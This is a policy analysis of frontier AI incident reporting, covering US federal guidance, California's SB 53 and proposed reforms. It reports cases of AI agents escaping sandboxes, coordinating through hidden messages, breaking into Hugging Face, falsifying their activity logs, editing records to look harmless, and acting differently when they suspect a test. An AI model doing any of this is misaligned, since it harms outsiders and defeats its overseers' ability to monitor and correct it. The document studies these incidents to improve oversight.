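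Security monitoring tools made the two quickest detections, flagging data leaving through Tor at AISI and unusual account activity at OpenAI. Anthropic found the January intrusion by reviewing old transcripts. Some kinds of event are also harder for the affected organization to detect. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but the police had little chance of tracing a false tip on a public form to a model under test, because it looks like any other false tip.

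The eight-day figure for OpenAI understates the delay. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet around 26 May, about eight weeks before the public learned of the problem.

### Evidence of harm and evidence of risk

These events belong in a record of harms because they affected people who had nothing to do with the tests. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and a volunteer had to fend off a campaign by invented people. At least one harm database already includes incidents from both before and after deployment. The AI Incident Database lists AISI's test as *Incident 1633* and also has a record of Adam Raine's death.

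These breaches are also warnings about unreleased models. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found tools that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service and used them to regain administrator access. That model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release. The two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, so Astra would not necessarily have done the same. The breach was still relevant to deciding how to test Astra.

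Developers can turn an incident into a test for the next model. Anthropic recreated one of the intrusions by its models as a simulation and tested two newer models in it, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so the result is hard to apply to real situations.

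Rates can be calculated for these incidents, unlike for chatbot harms, because the total number of test runs is known. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. Anthropic was looking for serious break-ins, whereas AISI counted any action beyond the limits of the test. AISI had also given its agents internet access and set some of them a task that seemed impossible. Its runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. None of these figures is a sensible estimate of how often a released model would misbehave with its safeguards on.

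The main reason to discount the warnings is that the models may have thought no real people were involved. The worry with GPT-6.2 Astra was that a model would behave better when it suspected a test. Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because it suspected one, in which case its test results would overstate the danger in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss such behaviour, and their findings support that advice. A model that uses bad reasoning to conclude that it is in a simulation could reach the same conclusion on a real job. The model's belief hardly matters for the record of harm, because the maintainer was a real person.

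### What GovAI recommends

Officials learned of most of these events because a company, a victim or AISI chose to publish them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, takes this as a sign that existing reporting laws have gaps. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, and the EU, which OpenAI did notify, does not require an outside investigation. Kara makes seven recommendations:

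1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
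7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

A law that also covered training, evaluation and internal use would close the gap between the two kinds of monitoring, since it would apply to an agent's effects on outsiders whether or not anyone had released the model. Tracing agents and retaining data would help detect breaches. If the agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI days earlier. Anthropic could find an intrusion from January only because it still had the transcripts in August.

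The argument for reporting near misses is that luck can determine whether the same failure is harmless or serious. AISI concluded that several of its cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance prevented it. A less careful maintainer would have accepted the malicious code. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May without causing any known harm, so a rule limited to actual harm would not have required a report until July. If OpenAI had been required to report the events of May and June, someone outside the company might have asked why testing was continuing.

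Near misses are hard to define narrowly enough. When Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts, the first filter, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged 9.2 million, and almost all of these were unimportant. A regulator that received even a small fraction of such cases would have too many to review. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), whose members include the companies that would have to report, warns that confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response can produce rules that are too broad to be useful. A workable rule might cover only cases in which an agent crossed a boundary set by its developer and was able to affect someone outside. Such a rule would have covered the events of 26 May at OpenAI, but not an agent that only looked up a web address.

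Independent investigation would address a different weakness, which is that the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited. GovAI argues that they identified useful lessons but left important questions open. OpenAI's technical report gives the date on which on-call staff let the test continue, but it focuses on technical lessons, and OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents when it published the report. An outside investigator with a legal mandate could ask who decided to let the test continue, what they knew and whether a deadline influenced them. AISI has a similar problem because it is both the tester and the main investigator of its own incident, and it has said it intends to work with METR on an independent review.

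Outside scrutiny has already helped uncover one intrusion, though indirectly. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while preparing material for METR, before METR had examined it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a permanent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, supported by mandatory reports from companies and voluntary reports from everyone else. Unlike METR, such an agency would not have to negotiate access again after each incident.

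Investigations take time, which is a problem for laws with short reporting deadlines. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* lists setting timelines too short for thorough analysis as a common mistake. A law could require a brief disclosure first and a detailed report later. OpenAI published a brief disclosure the day after it linked its agents to the breach and a detailed report five weeks later.

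### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Companies object that a candid report helps anyone who wants to sue them. A full account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, has to say that staff saw an alert and let the test continue, which is the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer would look for to prove negligence. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report late or to report as little as the law allows.

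The reaction to Anthropic's disclosure in October shows that the fear is reasonable. On the day Anthropic briefed it, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created that week, described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and any Americans who had been harmed, and insisted that all AI companies report incidents immediately and cooperate with law enforcement. As Curi and colleagues note, it did not say what would happen to a company that kept quiet. A company deciding whether to report an incident would therefore have known that reporting could bring demands like these, without knowing whether it would face any penalty for staying silent.

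A safe harbour is meant to change that comparison. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from a US think tank, suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, which auditors could help to detect, so staying silent would carry a legal risk too.

There is a serious case against letting a company escape a lawsuit by filing a report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. Without that liability, the company would have less reason to prevent a breach. Victims such as Hugging Face would lose the right to claim damages through no fault of their own, and would bear the losses so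 that the public could learn from the breach.

Companies may also report incidents without protection, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and the two companies had matched their evidence. Anthropic's disclosures about the visa forms and the police tip are better evidence that companies will report without protection, since Anthropic might well have kept those incidents secret. But nobody can count the incidents that companies found and did not disclose, so two examples are a poor guide to how common such disclosure is.

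Much of the disagreement goes away if the protection covers the report and not the conduct. A court could refuse to admit the report as evidence while leaving Hugging Face free to sue using its own logs and OpenAI's internal records. A company that reports could lose the protection if it reported late, left out important facts or failed to fix the problem. Companies would like stronger protection, because a report still tells victims that they have a claim. Yet that is a reason to require the report, since people cannot seek redress for something they do not know about. The police in Philadelphia, for example, could hardly have complained about a tip that they did not know was from a model.

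Liability can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that must report every incident it finds, and may be sued over each one, can protect itself by avoiding large searches, such as one of 481 million transcripts. A duty to report does not remove this incentive, and the delays in 2026 arose mostly because companies were slow to discover incidents. A safe harbour from liability gives companies some reason to search, particularly if it covers old incidents they discover themselves. A legal duty to keep transcripts and monitor tests would give them another.

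GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how much more candid legal protection would make companies. Regulators could offer the protection first for near misses, which usually have no victim whose legal claim it would weaken. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between learning and accountability, and near misses fall mostly under learning. If companies then reported many more events like those of May and June at OpenAI, regulators would have some evidence for extending the protection to incidents in which people were hurt.

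## The US federal government

Most of the companies behind the breaches of 2026 are American, but no federal law requires them to show the government a model before releasing it or to report an incident afterwards. The federal government relies on agreements, requests and published advice for both kinds of monitoring.

For about a year, the government had a firmer basis for monitoring AI risks before deployment. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the Commerce Department. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest. The administration began applying the requirement in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Companies did not yet have to follow a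 common standard, so they could report on quite different tests. The requirement also had a high threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, more than any publicly known model had used when Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House now describes its actions that month as "clearing barriers".

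### CAISSI

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the main federal body for monitoring the risks of commercial AI before deployment. It is part of the standards agency NIST, which describes the centre's task as facilitating testing and joint research on commercial systems (NIST, 2026). The centre began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The current name is in line with a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Federal documents therefore call ordinary AI agents "SI agents", but the term doesn't imply that they are smarter than people.

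The centre gets access to models by agreement. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. It could suggest safety improvements but had no power to delay a release. Later that year the centre and AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their results.

CAISSI has done this work with little money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That would put AISI's budget at about $80 million, although the United States has far more frontier developers to test. As in Britain, a company is helping to make the case for the body that tests it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

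CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. One lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still publishes other material, including October guidance on incidents, written with two other agencies. But guidance can't replace evidence about named models, such as July's assessment of Kimi K3, which outsiders could compare with a developer's own account.

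The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, also reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political advisers could influence decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the centre might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Others think that being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

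Britain's experience gives the second view some support. AISI has benefited from its closeness to Downing Street, where its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister. But AISI publishes many of its findings, so readers can compare them with what ministers say. Nobody outside the US government can check official statements against CAISI's unpublished evaluations in this way. If an adviser persuaded the centre to soften a finding, outsiders would not see the original, and an informal reporting line may leave no record of the request. Publishing evaluations on a fixed schedule, with dangerous details removed, would reduce this risk while letting the centre keep its access to the president.

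Another difficulty is that the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so a developer that volunteers a model is showing it to part of the department that restricted two Anthropic models in June (though apparently not because of a CAISI test). British MPs wanted to keep AISI separate from any regulator for much the same reason.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after the reports of agents escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The task force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups.

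The Force took its first significant action on incidents five days later, when Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa forms. The Force told developers to report such incidents "immediately" and to repair any damage without delay (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave a senior defence official, Emil Michael, the job of working out how laboratories should tell the federal government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael is the under secretary of war responsible for research and engineering.

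Companies were therefore told to report before there was a process for doing so. "Immediately" is also hard to interpret without a rule about when the reporting period starts. OpenAI's staff received an alert about agents in its package service in late June, but they had not made the connection between its agents and Hugging Face until 20 July. A company could reasonably count from either date.

Giving the job to a defence official makes sense for hacks and stolen models, but less so for harm to ordinary users. The Force has emphasised breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user gets around a model's safeguards). A process built around those incidents would probably not collect cases like Adam Raine's.

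### What counts as a control incident

The day after the Force's meeting, NIST, the NSA (the electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (which protects civilian networks and critical infrastructure) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document is voluntary, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models. According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), it also carries out part of the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for agencies to add AI to existing incident response.

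The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits its operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The limits can be implicit, so applying for a visa can count even if the developer never wrote "do not apply for visas." An action can also count without harming anyone outside the company.

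A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

Existing federal law defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to information or a computer system. Someone threatens its secrecy, accuracy or availability without authority, or breaks a law or security policy, or is about to. The computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as these examples show:

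| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An Anthropic model submitted real visa forms | Yes | Probably not, since it compromised no system |
| An OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet on 8 May and failed | At least a near miss | Arguably, because imminent threats count |
| An attacker hides commands in a web page, and an agent obeys them and leaks files | No, because the attacker directed it | Yes |
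| A criminal uses a model to break into a company | No, because the operator directed it | Yes |

This distinction helps evaluators identify what a developer needs to fix. If an attacker tricked the model into leaking files, the developer needs better defences against hidden commands, but those defences will not help if the model leaks files unprompted, because the problem is then the model's own behaviour.

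The boundary is still unclear in places. The word "significant" has no agreed scale. The agencies list severity scores as future work and ask each organisation to set its own, so two companies with identical agents could report different numbers of incidents. The NSA's press release (2026) also describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, whereas the joint document includes events that affect no outsider. A company that followed the press release might leave out an agent that escaped its sandbox and did nothing else, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in May.

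### From preparation to reporting

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They apply especially to models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, according to Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. Prepare: Developers limit each agent's access to what its task requires, route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and restrict communication between agents. They assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They also rehearse their response, bring in independent evaluators and give outsiders a way to report problems.
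2. Detect: They monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitoring systems themselves.
3. Respond: They collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
4. Recover: They verify and strengthen containment before letting agents run again.
5. Report: They coordinate with the people or organisations affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

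Much of this seems to address what went wrong over the summer. For example, limits on communication between agents should prevent another message board like the one at OpenAI. The recovery stage addresses OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests in July, days before agents escaped through a flaw the company had not found. However, no developer can verify that it has found every flaw.

According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for developers to reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. Tamper resistance matters more here than in most accident investigations because the agent under investigation may be able to edit the record. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 changed its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless, and logs that the agent cannot reach would preserve the original.

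Reports of incidents and near misses go to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Slides from a NIST workshop in May distinguish "information sharing", a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from "incident reporting", a formal notification to a designated authority. The October arrangement mixes the two, since it names the authorities but doesn't require companies to notify them. Michael's process may add another recipient, and it is unclear how that process will fit with the October arrangement.

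Hoefer thinks a body of such reports could show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Evaluators could then base tests on what agents have done. This is the best argument for the scheme, but it depends on the reports being reasonably complete. If only the most candid companies report, their agents will look the most dangerous, and the patterns will reflect companies' willingness to report as much as their agents' behaviour.

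Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. I agree on one important point, which is that victims gain no right to be told. The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but an organisation that receives a false form or loses data to an agent cannot enforce this and may not know that an agent was involved.

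### How one agency counts automated-vehicle crashes

Several federal agencies record harm to the public within their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration receives reports about medical devices, including those that use AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects consumers' complaints about fraud and other unfair practices. In September 2025, it also opened a one-time inquiry that ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children.

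Road safety comes closer to having a real register. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued *Standing General Order 2021-01*, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers systems that do all the driving in some conditions, such as those in robotaxis, and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

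A crash is reportable only if the system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before it. The company does not have to decide whether the software was to blame, so it cannot avoid reporting by claiming that it wasn't. The window also covers crashes in which the software hands control back to the driver just before impact.

Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if they involved fully automated systems and probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. The original order required a first report on serious crashes within a day and an update after ten days.

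When incident reporting is mandatory, the government can penalize a company for leaving out important facts, as it did after a robotaxi crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. An AI developer that left an equally important fact out of a voluntary report on a control incident would not break any rule in the October practices, though other laws on false statements might apply.

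NHTSA warns that its crash data are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance driven, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road. Robotaxi operators receive data from their vehicles automatically, whereas a manufacturer of driver-assistance systems may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Better monitoring can therefore make a company look worse. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of crashes as confidential business information, and Tesla has done so extensively.

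Calculating crash rates also requires the distance driven, which has had to come from the companies. Waymo publishes how far its robotaxis travel without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers over the same distance. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, so the public depends on the company for the mileage and much of the analysis, but the crash data come from a register to which Waymo must report by law.

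NHTSA combines this register with crash tests. The Associated Press contrasts those tests with AI testing because NHTSA publishes its results and sets national standards. The contrast is fair, but NHTSA does not approve each new car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. The agency buys many of the cars it tests from dealers, much as Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to buy AI systems available to any customer. NHTSA can let cars go on sale without its approval partly because it can order a recall if they prove defective. No federal agency has a comparable general power over AI models.

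A similar order for AI agents would be fairly easy to write. It could require developers to report whenever one of their agents had been acting on an outside system shortly before someone found damage there, whether or not they thought the agent had caused it. The design works less well for chatbots. A crash leaves a damaged vehicle at a known time, but a chatbot's developer may not learn that a user has died, and a 30-second window makes no sense for harm that builds up over months of conversation.

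### What no federal body records

Even for cyberattacks, which officials have counted for decades, no general federal reporting requirement is in force yet. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed the legal deadline for the final rule and then expected to finish it by September 2026, according to *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November.

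CISA has added more detail about attackers' techniques to its incident form. That should help investigators, but victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so AI's share of attacks would remain uncertain even if every attack were reported. The rule would also apply only to critical infrastructure, so it might not cover a company such as Hugging Face and almost certainly would not cover a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

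No federal body routinely counts deaths or injuries linked to general-purpose chatbots. None regularly collects data on how many users show signs of dependence or psychosis, or on how much people use each model, which it would need to calculate complaint rates. The FTC could request some of this data in another inquiry, but the answers would cover only one period, and the companies change their models every few months.

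### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for Congress to replace much of this voluntary system with law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation for frontier developers that would include:

- mandatory risk assessments;
- testing by outsiders;
- evaluators working inside the laboratories;
- a government power to block risky training;
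- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. His proposals would apply earlier than CAISI's agreements do, because they cover training and internal use as well as release. For instance, evaluators inside the laboratory might have questioned OpenAI's decision to let a test continue in June. The wait is meant to address a danger that tests before release would miss, since a company can use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it. But none of these measures would give the government a record of how chatbots affect their users.

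David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by imposing costs that large companies can afford and new competitors cannot. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei's company is one of the largest. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed his September call for a slowdown. Their support could mean that rivals see the same danger, or that all the established companies would benefit.

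The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Risk assessments and outside tests have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies unless Congress exempts them. The wait and the power to block training would mostly restrict companies that already have frontier models, including Anthropic. Capture could also happen later, when someone is chosen to set the tests and decide when a training run is too risky. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, but with $10 million a year and no permanent director, it would have to rely heavily on the companies for expertise and computing power.

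## California's frontier AI law

In California, evidence of AI risks and AI harms goes to the same office, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which prepares the state for disasters. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to OES and to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

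SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to the news site Mission Local. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose 2025 study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended principles based on "trust but verify". He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

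### Who has to report, and what

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two classes of company. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. The count includes any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with no revenue therefore has the lighter duties of the first class, even if it is valued at billions of dollars.

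| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least yearly | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time a new model is deployed | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | OES staff who need to know |
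| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | OES, which may pass it to other officials |

A framework covers how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for any of this. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. But large developers must then comply with their own frameworks, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

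The internal-use summaries can cover models that never get a transparency report. A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The summaries are the only regular documents from which OES could have learned about the risk from such a model, but they only have to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly.

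### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
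- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The conditions on the model's conduct can exclude an event with losses well above the financial threshold. For example, the $6.3 billion Binance theft would probably not qualify, because people directed it. Ongoing harm does not qualify either, because it does not arise from a single incident.

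A "critical safety incident", the kind that developers must report, is any of these:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

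If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to OES.

A death like Adam Raine's would probably not be reportable. The law does not define loss of control, but a chatbot that gives a user dangerous answers has not clearly escaped its developer's control. The OES register therefore covers a much narrower range of harms than the term "AI harms" suggests.

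### The Hugging Face breach, category by category

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Comparing the facts with the law's definitions shows why:

| Category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Agents broke into a company that hosts AI models and copied private code | Any known theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, and any injury |
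| Catastrophe | Agents that had escaped their developer's control carried out a cyberattack | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Agents got out of their sandbox | Any death or injury |
| Deception | Agents hid messages and falsified records | Arguably, a material increase in catastrophic risk |

The first three rows are clear, but the officials' conclusion about the deception category is open to argument because that category does not require harm. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The exclusion for evaluations does not clearly apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

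The remaining question is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for the answers to a test were nowhere near killing 50 people. A critic could reply that escaping a sandbox, coordinating in large numbers and falsifying records are abilities that a much worse attack would need. The law does not specify how large an increase in risk is material, and the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether the breach was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

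If the deception category did apply, the usefulness of a report would have depended on when the 15 days began. If they began around 26 May, when an OpenAI team noticed the message board, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. If they began on 20 July, when investigators connected the breach to OpenAI's agents, it would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

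### Was the threshold or the event the exception?

The breach was large, but other incidents also fell outside the law. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. None of these events is known to have injured anyone. Agents repeatedly broke into computer systems in 2026, while the injuries and catastrophes that SB 53 covers remained hypothetical.

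OES defends the threshold by saying that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, because an emergency office could miss a serious report among thousands of minor ones. The threshold also reflects what legislators believed when they wrote it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's briefing *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) described the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote", though potentially catastrophic.

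However, the law's findings give incident reporting the broader purpose of helping the government monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge. The threshold is too high for that purpose. Officials would hear about an event that killed 50 people even if the developer didn't report it, but they are much less likely to hear about a model escaping without hurting anyone.

In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted "serious incident" to cover only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would meet this definition. The events of 26 May probably would not, because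 the agents had got past only OpenAI's own controls. Nor would the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by mid-November, including ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The recommendations came on 18 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that they call for baseline standards set by the state. They also call for a kill switch, which had been in the bill Newsom vetoed.

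In December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The lower threshold would not put the Hugging Face breach in the catastrophe category, since nobody was hurt. It would strengthen the case under the deception category, because an increased risk of one serious injury is much easier to show than an increased risk of 50. The disclosure requirement would cover the breach more directly, if legislators can define loss of control. Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the incidents it covers still have no settled definition four years later.

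On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any resulting profits. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office. A court may establish what OpenAI knew and when, but much later than an incident report could have.

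### Who learns from the reports

Incident reports to OES and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. OES or the attorney general can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. These recipients may get redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025).

From January 2027, OES must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity may make companies more candid, but it is hard to preserve when there are so few companies. A report on one well-known incident would either identify the company or leave out most of what others could learn from it. If the first report contains no incidents, readers will not know whether no incidents qualified or companies failed to report them. Bauer-Kahan told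 the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

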